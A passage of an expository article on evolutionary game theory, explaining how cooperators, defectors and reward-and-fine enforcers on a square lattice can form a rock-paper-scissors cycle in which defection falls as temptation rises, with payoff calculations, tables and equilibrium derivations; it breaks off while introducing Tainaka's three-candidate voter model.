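# Cyclic dominance among cooperators, defectors and enforcers on a lattice, and why defection can fall as temptation rises

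## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, with two strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy, or descend from, those who do well. One of its oldest problems is how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by exploiting the rest, and its standard model of that problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In the spatial version, players occupy the sites of a grid, or lattice, and play with and copy only their neighbours. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) traces this work back to Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 computer simulations, in which cooperators survived on a lattice even though defection pays better in any single encounter. Later modellers added more strategies, and a population with three can behave like a game of rock-paper-scissors. The two-strategy game is the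 baseline, and the three-strategy results look strange compared with it.

### Payoffs, and why defection wins when everyone mixes

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward R if both cooperate and a punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* defines the game by two conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition ensures that the pair's total payoff is highest when both cooperate. Modellers usually fix R = 1 and P = 0, which leaves T and S free.

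| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 1 | S |
| Defector earns | T | 0 |

Defection earns T instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of a negative S against a defector. It is therefore the better reply to either choice, and two players who reason this way end up with 0 each when they could have had 1 by cooperating.

Even when S is small, its sign determines the type of dilemma. If S is positive and T is above 1, *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) classes the game as a snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which cooperators and defectors can coexist without any spatial structure. Many lattice studies set S = 0, the boundary between the two games, which physicists call the weak prisoner's dilemma. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2024), in *Suppressing defection by increasing temptation*, chose S = −0.1 to make the game a proper prisoner's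 dilemma.

In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors earn more on average than cooperators. Let ρ be the fraction of cooperators and let each player meet z others. A cooperator then earns z[ρ + (1 − ρ)S] on average and a defector earns zρT. The difference, z[ρ(T − 1) − (1 − ρ)S], is positive for every ρ between 0 and 1 as long as T > 1 and S < 0. With T = 1.6, S = −0.1, four encounters each and a population split evenly, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors 3.2. If players copy high earners, defection spreads and incomes fall, from 4 each when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

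### The lattice and the imitation rule

On the square lattice, each player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. The edges of the grid wrap round, so no player sits at a boundary. Each player uses the same strategy against all four neighbours, and its income is the sum of the four payoffs.

Strategies change by imitation. The computer picks a player at random and then one of that player's neighbours at random. If their strategies differ, the player adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

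1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]),

where both payoffs are the summed incomes. The parameter K is the noise: it sets how often players copy a neighbour who earns less. Lee and colleagues use K = 0.1, a common choice. Suppose a player earns 1.8 and the chosen neighbour earns 1.6. The exponent is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the player switches to the poorer strategy with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. If the computer had picked the same two players in the opposite order, the poorer one would have switched with probability 0.88. Larger gaps leave almost nothing to chance. A player who is 1.3 ahead makes the mistaken switch about twice in a million attempts.

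Under the same rule, cooperators die out in well-mixed populations. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, derive the rate of change of the cooperators' share, ρ, as −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[(U_D − U_C)/2K], where U_D and U_C are the average incomes of defectors and cooperators and K is the level of noise. Since U_D is always larger than U_C, the rate is negative at every level of noise, and more noise only slows the decline.

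Simulated time is measured in Monte Carlo steps. Each step consists of as many imitation attempts as there are players, so each player has on average one chance to change strategy. Lee and colleagues typically let 10,000 steps pass on lattices with 1,000 or 1,200 players per side, by which time the shares of the strategies have settled. The long-run average share of a strategy is its stationary fraction, and almost every result about these models concerns stationary fractions. Szabó and colleagues found that in the two-strategy game on the square lattice, these fractions do not depend on the starting mix of strategies.

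### What clustering does for cooperators

A cooperator on a lattice can have mostly cooperators as neighbours even when most of the population defects. Players copy their neighbours, so those with the same strategy form clusters. Cooperators inside a cluster earn the full payoff from one another, while defectors far from any cluster earn nothing. Whether a cluster grows or shrinks depends on the players along its border.

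The sums below apply Lee and colleagues' payoffs, with T = 1.6 and S = −0.1, to two shapes of border. The sums do not appear in their paper. A staircase border runs diagonally across the grid, so it consists entirely of corners.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Defecting neighbours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on a straight border | 3 | 1 | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |
| Defector on a straight border | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
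| Cooperator on a staircase border | 2 | 2 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| Defector on a staircase border | 2 | 2 | 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 |

On the straight border, cooperators earn much more than defectors, so a defector who compares incomes with a cooperator across the border will almost certainly switch to cooperation. On the staircase, defectors earn more. Each player there has two neighbours of each kind, as in an evenly split well-mixed population, so cooperators again earn 1.8 and defectors 3.2. More generally, Szabó and Hauert describe in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* how, for suitable payoffs, clusters of cooperators expand along straight boundaries while defectors invade them along corners and irregular boundaries. Both strategies persist when the two movements balance.

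Cooperators have a large advantage on a straight border. In general the cooperator there earns 3 + S and the defector T, so with S = −0.1 cooperators should advance for any temptation below 2.9. But their advance makes the border uneven. If one defector on the line converts, the new cooperator has three defecting neighbours and earns only 0.7. The defectors on either side of it now touch two cooperators each and earn 3.2, more than the 2.9 of the cooperators directly behind them, so defectors can push back in both places. If one of those cooperators compares its payoff with that of the defector in front, it will defect with probability 0.95.

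That counterattack works only if 2T exceeds 3 + S, which here means T must be above 1.45. On a staircase border, though, defectors earn more than cooperators whenever T is greater than 1 + S, which is true in every prisoner's dilemma. How far cooperation can survive therefore depends on how often borders take each shape, which the payoffs alone do not determine. Cooperators can earn more than neighbouring defectors even at a corner. The cooperator at the corner of a rectangular block earns 1.8, while the defectors touching it earn 1.6.

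Under Nowak and May's original rule, borders stayed straight. All players updated at once, and each copied the highest earner in its neighbourhood. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, analyse the version with eight neighbours, diagonals included, and S = 0. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite earns 3T, so cooperators advance as long as T is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the border freezes. A cooperator at the edge then earns less than the defector opposite, but it copies a neighbouring cooperator in the interior, who earns 8. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) cites the same range for rectangular blocks of cooperators at least three players wide in each direction, which defectors cannot invade.

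This protection mostly disappears when players update one at a time and consult a single random neighbour. Szabó and Fáth report that invasion fronts then become irregular, which favours defectors, and that cooperation survives only up to a lower level of temptation.

The number of dimensions still matters. On a one-dimensional chain, a cooperator at a border earns at most 1 + S and a defector there earns at least T, so, as Szabó and colleagues point out, cooperators always lose. On a two-dimensional lattice, a cooperator can have support from several sides at once.

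### The temptation at which cooperators disappear

Szabó and colleagues studied a square lattice with only cooperators and defectors, holding S at zero while raising the temptation (b in their notation). As common sense predicts, the cooperators' stationary fraction fell steadily, reaching zero at a threshold. Beyond the threshold only defectors remain, and cooperation cannot return because players can copy only strategies they see in other players.

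The temptation above which cooperators die out is low, at most about 1.1 according to Szabó and Fáth. This threshold depends on the noise, K. It peaks near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 when K becomes very small or very large. Szabó and Fáth put it at 1.073 for K = 0.4. At a temptation of 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151, so a moderate amount of noise helps them on this lattice. Szabó and Tőke's earlier model had a much higher threshold, 1.85 at K = 0.1, but its players also played against themselves. That adds 1 to every cooperator's income and nothing to a defector's, so the two models' thresholds are not comparable.

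Close to the threshold, the remaining cooperators form small colonies that move around the lattice, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Their share is roughly proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58. Many otherwise unrelated models of extinction in two dimensions have the same exponent, and physicists call this family directed percolation.

Recent simulations agree, and they suggest that a negative S makes it harder for cooperators to survive. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, used a triangular lattice, with six neighbours per player, and held T at 1.1. They found that cooperators survive only if S is above about 0.0375. A positive S belongs to the snowdrift game, so no cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma at that temptation. In a well-mixed population the boundary would lie at S = 0, so the lattice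 made survival harder in this case.

Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, used a square lattice with noise equivalent to K = 0.1 and a temptation of only 1.02. A mixture of cooperators and defectors occupied the lattice at S = 0 but disappeared at S = −0.04. This evidence is less direct because the model also included a third strategy, which takes a fixed income whatever the partner does, and which spread when the mixture failed. Cooperation also depends on incentives in the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the partner a benefit. In the two-strategy simulations of *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026), cooperation falls as the cost rises relative to the benefit.

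For Lee and colleagues' payoffs, 1.1 is therefore a generous upper limit on the temptation at which unaided cooperators can survive. With S = −0.1 and K = 0.1, clustering probably cannot save them at any temptation above 1, and at T = 1.6 they cannot survive, even if a straight border seems to favour them.

### Three strategies in a circle

With two strategies, either one eliminates the other or they share the lattice. A third strategy makes cyclic dominance possible. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) defines this as an arrangement of three strategies in which each beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Here "X beats Y" means that X spreads into Y's territory where the two meet. In terms borrowed from ecology, a strategy's predator is the one that beats it, and its prey is the one it beats. Rock's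 predator is therefore paper, and its prey is scissors.

A modeller can write such a cycle into the rules, but it also forms unplanned. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) lists social dilemmas in which it emerged once players could punish, reward or decline to take part. Defectors still beat cooperators in these games, but they now lose to another strategy.

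A higher temptation raises only the defectors' payoff, and in the two-strategy game it drives cooperators to extinction. But when Lee and colleagues added a third strategy that punishes defectors and rewards cooperators, they found conditions in which the defectors' share of the population fell as the temptation rose.

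## How an enforcer closes the cycle

The third strategy in Lee and colleagues' model is the smart cooperator, M. It cooperates with anyone who cooperates, recognises defectors (D) and gives them nothing to exploit, and hands out rewards and fines. M rarely wins outright because it loses some payoff in every interaction to use these powers, while plain cooperators (C) collect its rewards without this loss. Defectors already beat plain cooperators when the temptation is high, so to complete a cycle, M has to spread among defectors and plain cooperators have to spread among M.

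### The smart cooperator's payoffs

Each entry below is the payoff to the strategy on the left. The numbers are for W = 0.3, G = 0.5, U = 0.2, S = −0.1 and T = 1.6, the values Lee and colleagues used to test the cycle.

| | Against M | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| M earns | 1 + W − G = 0.8 | 1 − G = 0.5 | −G = −0.5 |
| C earns | 1 + W = 1.3 | 1 | S = −0.1 |
| D earns | −U = −0.2 | T = 1.6 | 0 |

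C and D play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with each other. M gives any cooperative partner, whether C or another M, a reward W on top of the usual 1. A defector who meets M gains nothing and pays a fine U. M pays a cost G in every encounter. It therefore earns −G against a defector, 1 − G against a plain cooperator (who gives no reward), and 1 + W − G against another M.

G is the total payoff M gives up to watch partners and maintain the incentives. It does not depend on W or U, so a modeller can raise the reward or the fine without increasing G. Despite its protection against exploitation, M loses 0.5 in an encounter with a defector at these values, while a plain cooperator loses only 0.1. M's advantage is that the defector gets −0.2 instead of 1.6.

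Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) had used a similar matrix for a well-mixed population in *How "punishing evil and promoting good" promotes cooperation in social dilemma*. Lee and colleagues object that defectors in that model can still profit from meeting the enforcer, and that plain cooperators reward the enforcer although they have no extra resources to do so. In the corrected matrix, the temptation T appears only where a defector meets a plain cooperator, so changing T does not directly affect any encounter that involves M.

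### Enforcers beat defectors only in groups

The calculations from here on apply Lee and colleagues' payoffs and imitation rule to small arrangements of players. They are not in the paper.

A single M surrounded by four defectors earns 4 × (−0.5) = −2. Each of those neighbours meets one M and three defectors, and earns −0.2. When the M compares incomes with any of them, it is almost certain to become a defector. It would earn more than they do only if the fine exceeded four times the cost, which is 2 here.

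Two adjacent M players do better than a lone one but still earn less than the defectors beside them. Each gains 0.8 from the other and loses a total of 1.5 against three defectors, for a payoff of −0.7, while the neighboring defectors earn −0.2.

A two-by-two block of M players succeeds. Each member has two M neighbours and two defecting ones, and earns 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. An adjacent defector touches one member of the block and earns −0.2. A defector that compares its payoff with a member's will almost certainly switch to M, while the probability that a member making the same comparison switches to defection is about 0.0003.

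Whether an M out-earns a neighbouring defector depends on how many M neighbours each has. An M with j M neighbours earns 1.3j − 2, and a defector with k M neighbours earns −0.2k. An M with at least two M neighbours therefore earns more than any defector next to it. An M with only one earns less than a neighbouring defector, unless all four of that defector's neighbours are M.

Blocks therefore grow unevenly. A defector that converts at the edge of a block usually has only one M neighbour at first, so it earns −0.7 and often reverts to defection. The block behind it remains safe, so conversions continue. Once two adjacent defectors along the same side have both converted, each has two M neighbours and earns 0.6, and the block has gained a secure new row.

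M thus needs a foothold before it can spread, and a random starting state provides many. If the three strategies begin with equal shares, any given two-by-two square consists entirely of M with probability 1/81, so a lattice of a million players has about 12,000 such squares. Most of them will border on a mixture of strategies, and not all will survive, but M's spread does not depend on any single square.

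### Plain cooperators free-ride on the enforcers

A plain cooperator contributes as much to each partner as M does and benefits from enforcement, but leaves the enforcing to others. Game theorists call such a player a second-order free rider, to distinguish it from the ordinary free rider, a defector, which benefits from cooperation without cooperating.

A single C surrounded by M earns 4 × 1.3 = 5.2. Each M beside it has three M neighbours and one C, so it earns 3 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.9. These neighbours will copy the cooperator the first time they compare payoffs with it, so C can spread without first forming a cluster.

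Where no defectors are near, every player earns 1 from each of its four neighbours, plus W for each neighbour who is an M. Each M then loses 4G. If a C has k neighbours of type M and an adjacent M has j, the C earns 4G + (k − j)W more than the M. The M can have at most two more M neighbours than the C, because the M has at least one C neighbour and the C has at least one M neighbour. C therefore earns more than M on every border, whatever its shape, as long as G is greater than W/2. At W = 0.3, G = 0.5 is well above this threshold.

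The table gives the fate of a single invader for all six pairings.

| Lone invader | Residents | Invader's income | Income of a resident beside it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | 6.4 | 2.9 | spreads |
| C | M | 5.2 | 2.9 | spreads |
| M | D | −2.0 | −0.2 | dies out |
| C | D | −0.4 | 1.6 | dies out |
| M | C | 2.0 | 4.3 | dies out |
| D | M | −0.8 | 1.9 | dies out |

A lone defector can invade a population of cooperators, and a lone cooperator can invade a population of enforcers, but neither a lone enforcer nor a lone cooperator can invade a population of defectors. The cycle closes because enforcers can invade defectors as a group. Groups of cooperators have the additional problem that defectors exploit them wherever the border is irregular.

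Enforcement can survive free riding. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated a public goods game on a lattice. Players pay into a common pot, and the group shares the multiplied total equally. Punishers also paid a cost, but only for each defector they fined. Punishers and plain cooperators formed separate clusters with defectors in between, so the two hardly competed directly. Punishers held out better against defectors than cooperators did, and moved into the areas that cooperators lost. With large enough fines, punishers eventually eliminated both other strategies.

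In that model, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same once no defectors are left to fine. M pays G even in a fully cooperative neighbourhood, so plain cooperators have a steady advantage wherever they touch M. A cycle can also arise without a permanent cost. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, observed one with punishers who paid only when they punished. Defectors invaded the plain cooperators, plain cooperators exploited the punishers, and punishers invaded the defectors.

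Enforcers who only give rewards can also close the cycle. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, added cooperators who give up some of their own payoff to reward other cooperators. When the return on contributions was low and the reward was large but took little from the giver, these rewarding players outperformed defectors. Plain cooperators then spread among the rewarding players, but those with no rewarding players nearby soon lost to defectors, which completed the cycle.

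### Straight borders and rough ones

On a long straight border between M and D, an M at the front has three M neighbours and one defector, and earns 3(1 + W − G) − G. The defector opposite earns −U, so M leads by 3 + 3W − 4G + U, which is 2.1 at the test values. On a straight border between C and M, the cooperator earns 4 + W and the M earns 4 + 3W − 4G, so C leads by 4G − 2W, which is 1.4 at the same values.

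Both results have the direction a cycle requires. However, the two-strategy calculation showed that the cooperator also leads on a straight border between C and D, which, taken literally, would break the cycle. The next table adds the staircase border, where every player has two neighbours of each kind.

| Border | Lead on a straight border | Lead on a staircase border |
|---|---|---|
| M and D | M by 2.1 | M by 1.0 |
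| C and M | C by 1.4 | C by 2.0 |
| C and D | C by 1.3 | D by 1.4 |

On both border shapes, enforcers have the advantage over defectors, and cooperators have the advantage over enforcers. Only the contest between cooperators and defectors depends on the shape. As in the two-strategy game, advancing cooperators make a bump in the border, which gives the defectors beside it a chance to advance.

The same bump on M's border gives defectors no such opportunity. The defectors beside it now face two enforcers each and are fined twice, so they earn −0.4, while the M players behind the line earn 1.9. The isolated convert may go back to defecting, but the line of M players behind it stays in place.

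The size of a strategy's income lead is also a poor guide to how fast it advances. On a straight border, M's lead over D is larger than C's lead over M, yet M should advance more slowly. A cooperator who pushes into M's territory earns more than everyone it meets there, so it stays. An M who pushes into defectors' territory earns −0.7 until a neighbour joins it. Under the imitation rule, with the rest of the border held still, it reverts to defection before that happens in nearly six cases out of ten. A bigger lead adds little speed once the probability of copying the richer neighbour is close to 1. Speed then depends on how often the border passes through arrangements in which the invader is weak.

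The straight-border sum can also mislead about the effect of the reward. By the formula 4G − 2W, a larger reward should help M against C. Lee and colleagues found the opposite at very low cost, where M could take over the population only if W stayed below a threshold. Above it, plain cooperation was the better choice. This is likely because a lone cooperator's lead over the surrounding M players is 4G + W, which grows with the reward since the cooperator touches four enforcers and each of those players touches three.

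The shape of a border also matters in other models. Perc and Szolnoki started a simulation with a rough border between defectors and punishers who imposed a constant fine. They left out plain cooperators, so no one could free-ride on the punishment. The border grew rougher, and defectors took over. When the punishers could instead raise their fines wherever defectors were gaining ground, they straightened the border and won.

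*Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* studies defectors, cooperators and tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates with cooperators but not with defectors. The paper estimates that defectors advance into cooperators faster than tit-for-tat advances into defectors, which matches the reasoning about M. But a calculation based on average behaviour disagreed strongly with the simulations, and the paper attributes the gap to fluctuations in the speed of the borders between strategies.

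Enforcers can raise cooperators' payoffs where all three strategies meet. Suppose a single row of cooperators separates M from D. Each cooperator in the row has an M behind it and collects one reward, so it earns 3.2 instead of the 2.9 it would earn with another C there. Defectors beside a bump also earn 3.2, so a cooperator who compares itself with one of them defects with probability 0.5 instead of 0.95. Enforcers therefore protect the cooperators who are displacing them, an effect that calculations for two strategies at a time leave out.

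### Watching the borders move

Simulation avoids these difficulties. Lee and colleagues divided a lattice into separate blocks of defectors, cooperators and enforcers, then ran the imitation rule at a temptation of T = 1.6. Defectors invaded the cooperators' block, cooperators invaded the enforcers' block, and enforcers invaded the defectors' block. The enforcers advanced most slowly.

In one update out of a million, the program gives a player a random strategy instead of applying the imitation rule. Defectors who appeared this way inside the cooperators' block formed growing patches, as did cooperators who appeared among M. Single M players also appeared among cooperators, but they did not spread. All three outcomes agree with the table of lone invaders.

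The test shows which strategy beats which for one set of payoffs, but it doesn't measure how fast. Researchers have used the same method to find this kind of cycle in several related models. Szolnoki and Perc used prepared blocks on a lattice of 100 by 100 to demonstrate the cycle with rewarding cooperators, and saw similar patterns emerge from random starting states when the lattice was large enough. Perc and Szolnoki arranged their defectors, punishers and plain cooperators in layers. In an earlier paper by Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023), taxes helped to pay for punishment. Defectors, plain cooperators and punishing cooperators again replaced one another in turn, this time in rotating spirals.

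Prepared blocks are useful because a small lattice started from a random arrangement can lose a strategy by chance. Szolnoki and Perc point out that one of the two remaining strategies then takes over the whole lattice. If defectors disappeared from Lee and colleagues' lattice, for example, plain cooperators would have no predator and would replace M. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review by Perc, Jordan and colleagues, calls the stability of such cycles in structured populations "always rather precarious".

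### Why the cycle needs neighbours

In a well-mixed population, the same payoffs produce no lasting cycle. The following derivation is not in Lee and colleagues' paper. Let m, c and d be the shares of M, C and D, which add up to 1. The average payoffs per encounter are

M: (1 + W)m + c − G

C: (1 + W)m + c − |S|d

D: Tc − Um

M and C receive the same income from cooperative partners and differ only in their losses. M loses G in every encounter, while C loses |S| whenever it meets a defector. M therefore out-earns C only if the defectors' share, d, is greater than G/|S|. At G = 0.5 and |S| = 0.1 that ratio is 5, but d cannot exceed 1, so C out-earns M in every possible mixture and M dwindles relative to C. Once M is scarce enough, defectors out-earn cooperators and take over.

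Universal defection is also secure against newcomers. When everyone defects, each player earns 0, whereas a rare M would earn −G and a rare C would earn S. If G is positive and S is negative, any player who deviates alone does worse, so universal defection is a strict equilibrium, however large the fine is. In a well-mixed population, a rare M fines defectors so seldom that their average income hardly changes. On a lattice, however, its fines fall on the neighbours with whom it compares incomes, and some of its neighbours can also be M players even when M is rare overall.

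Even without a lattice to keep its members together, M can out-earn D if it is common enough. In a well-mixed population of only M and D, this happens once M's share exceeds G/(1 + W + U), which is one third at the test values. But M cannot reach that share by spreading from a few individuals, and if it started above the threshold, plain cooperators would undo its success when they arrived.

A mixture of all three strategies can be in equilibrium only if G is very small. M and C earn the same when d = G/|S|. Setting D's payoff equal to theirs then gives

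m = [(T − 1)(1 − d) + G] / (T + W + U)

c = [(1 + W + U)(1 − d) − G] / (T + W + U)

c is positive only if G is less than |S|(1 + W + U)/(1 + W + U + |S|). With the other values unchanged, that limit is about 0.094, less than a fifth of the cost in the border test. At G = 0.05, the population is one-half defectors, one-third plain cooperators and one-sixth M, and every strategy earns 0.5.

This equilibrium is unstable. If the defectors' share rises from 50 to 51 per cent while cooperators still outnumber M two to one, defectors earn 0.490, M 0.489 and cooperators 0.488. Defectors now earn the most, so the disturbance grows.

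The same holds whenever the three-way equilibrium exists. Let u = m/(m + c) be M's share of the non-defectors. Under replicator dynamics, the standard model in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average, the two shares change at the rates

u: u(1 − u)(|S|d − G)

d: d(1 − d)A

where A is the defectors' payoff minus the average payoff of everyone else. At the equilibrium, a small change in u has no effect on its own rate of change. A small increase in d raises A by |S|[d/(1 − d) + 1 − u] per unit, which is always positive. The trace of the system's Jacobian matrix, the sum of these two self-effects, is then positive, and an equilibrium with a positive trace cannot be stable. In the example with G = 0.05, the shares spiral outwards. Copying by the lattice model's imitation rule gives the same verdict, because for small payoff differences its average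 effect is proportional to replicator dynamics. Universal defection is the only stable equilibrium.

Other enforcers do no better when everyone mixes. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analysed punishers who are exploited like other cooperators and bear an extra cost to fine defectors. These punishers earn a plain cooperator's income minus the cost of punishing times the share of defectors, so they earn less than plain cooperators whenever defectors are present. M avoids the sucker's payoff, which is why it can match C when its cost is very low. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, punishers, plain cooperators and defectors cannot coexist in equilibrium unless an outside institution favours the punishers. Helbing and colleagues likewise say that defectors win when everyone interacts with everyone.

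Cyclic dominance can occur without a lattice. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* describes cycles that can continue endlessly under replicator dynamics. In such a cycle, each strategy can spread from rarity among players of the strategy it beats. M cannot do this among defectors in a well-mixed population, so it needs the local groups that a lattice allows.

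Whether local interaction helps enforcers can also depend on how strong the punishment is. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) compares punishment in well-mixed populations and on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. With strong punishment, defectors died out on the network from every starting mixture, while in the well-mixed population some starting mixtures led to universal defection however severe the punishment. With mild punishment, fewer starting mixtures led to cooperation on the network than in the well-mixed population.

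## Why strengthening one strategy in a cycle helps the strategy that beats it

The payoffs of the smart-cooperator model produce no lasting cycle when everyone mixes, but a simpler model does. It leaves out payoffs and assumes that when two different strategies meet, one replaces the other at a fixed rate. Ecologists use it for species that compete for space, and physicists study it as the simplest version of rock-paper-scissors. Its equilibrium shows how a strategy can end up with fewer players when it spreads faster.

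### Equilibrium shares with fixed invasion rates

Suppose that D replaces C at rate v1, C replaces M at rate v2, and M replaces D at rate v3. In a well-mixed population, two strategies meet in proportion to the product of their shares. If D, C and M stand for the shares, which add up to 1, they change at the rates

D: D(v1·C − v3·M)

C: C(v2·M − v1·D)

M: M(v3·D − v2·C)

Each strategy grows by invading its prey and shrinks as its predator invades it. All three shares stay constant when the brackets are zero, which happens at

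D = v2 / (v1 + v2 + v3)

C = v3 / (v1 + v2 + v3)

M = v1 / (v1 + v2 + v3)

Durrett and Levin (1998) derive these shares for three competing species in *Spatial Aspects of Interspecific Competition*. Szabó and Fáth summarize the result by saying that a strategy's equilibrium share is proportional to the rate at which its prey invades. M's prey is D, so M's share is proportional to v1, the rate at which D invades C. In the formula for D's share, v1 appears only in the denominator, so raising v1 always lowers that share.

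The next table applies the formula with v2 and v3 fixed at 1.

| v1 | D | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

When v1 doubles from 1 to 2, defectors invade cooperators twice as fast, yet the shares of defectors and cooperators both fall from a third to a quarter. The enforcers' share rises from a third to a half.

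Enforcers (M) gain players from defectors (D) and lose players to cooperators (C), so M's share stays constant only if D and C are in the ratio v2 to v3. Changing v1 does not affect that ratio, so D and C remain equal. C gains players from M and loses them to D. If each defector now converts cooperators twice as fast, C's share stays constant only if there are twice as many enforcers per defector for it to invade. With two enforcers for every defector, D and C each hold a quarter of the population and M holds half.

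If each strategy has a third of the population when v1 doubles, defectors at first replace cooperators and grow to 41 per cent. Enforcers then have more defectors to invade and fewer cooperators invading them, so they grow to two-thirds of the population, while defectors fall to about 12 per cent. With so few defectors left, cooperators recover by invading enforcers, the population returns to equal thirds, and the cycle repeats. These figures come from solving the three equations and do not appear in the sources.

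Szabó and Fáth show that in a well-mixed population, the product of the three shares, each raised to the power of its prey's invasion rate, stays constant. The population therefore keeps moving around the equilibrium on a closed loop and never settles. The equilibrium formula still gives the long-run average shares, because each strategy returns to its starting share after a complete loop. Its average growth rate over the loop is therefore zero, so the average shares must satisfy the same conditions as the equilibrium.

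### Why the cycle must have an odd number of strategies

When one strategy becomes more common, its prey declines, and the strategy which that prey beats grows. In a cycle of three, this last strategy is the predator of the first, so the first strategy's initial increase leads to its own decline.

In a cycle of four species, the effect of strengthening one returns to it with the same sign and reinforces the change. Szabó and Fáth describe lattice simulations in which one of four species invades at an adjustable rate while the other three invade at rate 1. All four survive only if the adjustable rate is between about 0.86 and 1.18. Above that range, both the prey and the predator of the strengthened species die out, so the strengthened species benefits. With five species, the reversal returns, and the strengthened species ends with the lowest share and its predator with the highest.

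### Balanced flows on a lattice

Different regions of a lattice go through the cycle at different times, so their ups and downs cancel out. Durrett and Levin simulated three species on a lattice of 480 by 480 sites, with invasion rates of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The share of one species fluctuated wildly within a window of 30 by 30 sites, oscillated smoothly in a window of 120 by 120, and was almost constant over the whole lattice after an initial adjustment.

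Constant shares impose a condition on the borders between strategies. The argument that follows uses only the replacement rule and is not taken from a paper. Let p(DC) be the fraction of neighbouring pairs that consist of a defector and a cooperator, and define p(CM) and p(MD) in the same way. Defectors gain players at a rate proportional to v1·p(DC) and lose them at a rate proportional to v3·p(MD). These must be equal if the defectors' share is to stay constant. The same reasoning applies to the other two strategies, so

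v1·p(DC) = v2·p(CM) = v3·p(MD)

The same number of players therefore crosses each of the three borders per unit of time. This fixes the relative frequencies of the three kinds of mixed pairs exactly, however the strategies are arranged. When all rates are 1, each kind makes up a third of the mixed pairs. After v1 doubles, defector-cooperator pairs make up a fifth, and the other two kinds make up two-fifths each.

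The shares depend on one more thing. Because of clustering, unlike neighbours are rarer than they would be if the same players stood in random order. Let g(DC) be the actual number of defector–cooperator pairs divided by the number expected in a random arrangement, and likewise for the other pairs. The balance of flows then gives

D : C : M = v2·g(CM) : v3·g(MD) : v1·g(DC)

If clustering reduces all three kinds of contact by the same factor, the factor cancels and the well-mixed formula is exact. Otherwise the formula is an approximation, but doubling v1 still increases the ratio of enforcers to defectors unless g(DC) falls by at least half relative to g(CM).

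He, Mobilia and Täuber (2010), in *Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates*, measured the error for strongly unequal rates, averaging 50 runs on a lattice of 256 by 256 sites. In their cycle, the slowest invader beats the middle one, which beats the fastest, which beats the slowest.

| Species | Invasion rate | Share by the formula | Share on the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
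| Slowest | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Fastest | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The formula gives the right order, but the middle species' share is eight percentage points lower than predicted and the slowest species' is seven points higher. Because the flows balance, we can work backwards from these shares to how often each pair of species met. Allowing for their numbers, the fastest and slowest species met each other about 25 to 30 per cent less often than either of the other pairs did. A likely reason is that a fast invader soon uses up the prey beside it.

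Other lattice results are closer to the formula. In *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies*, Mansfield (2006) ran a similar simulation with rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the shares settled very near the predicted values. He and colleagues also let the slowest species' invasion rate vary from site to site between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2, and this made almost no difference. They explain that the equilibrium shares depend almost linearly on the rates, so local variations average out.

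The lattice changes the timing of the cycle more than each strategy's share. For the rates in the table, the well-mixed equations predict that a small disturbance takes about 27 time steps to go round the cycle. In He and colleagues' simulations, it took about 48 steps, and the oscillations died away.

### Tainaka's election

Tainaka (1993), in *Paradoxical effect in a three-candidate voter model*, found a similar reversal when he left the invasion rates equal and instead applied an outside force to one strategy.

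In his model, each voter on a 160 by 160 lattice supports one of three candidates. When neighbours with different preferences consult each other, a supporter of candidate 1 converts a supporter of 2, a supporter of 2 converts a supporter of 3, and a supporter of 3 converts a supporter of 1. News coverage favours candidate 1 and damages candidate 3, so supporters of 3 also switch to 1 at a rate b without consulting anyone.

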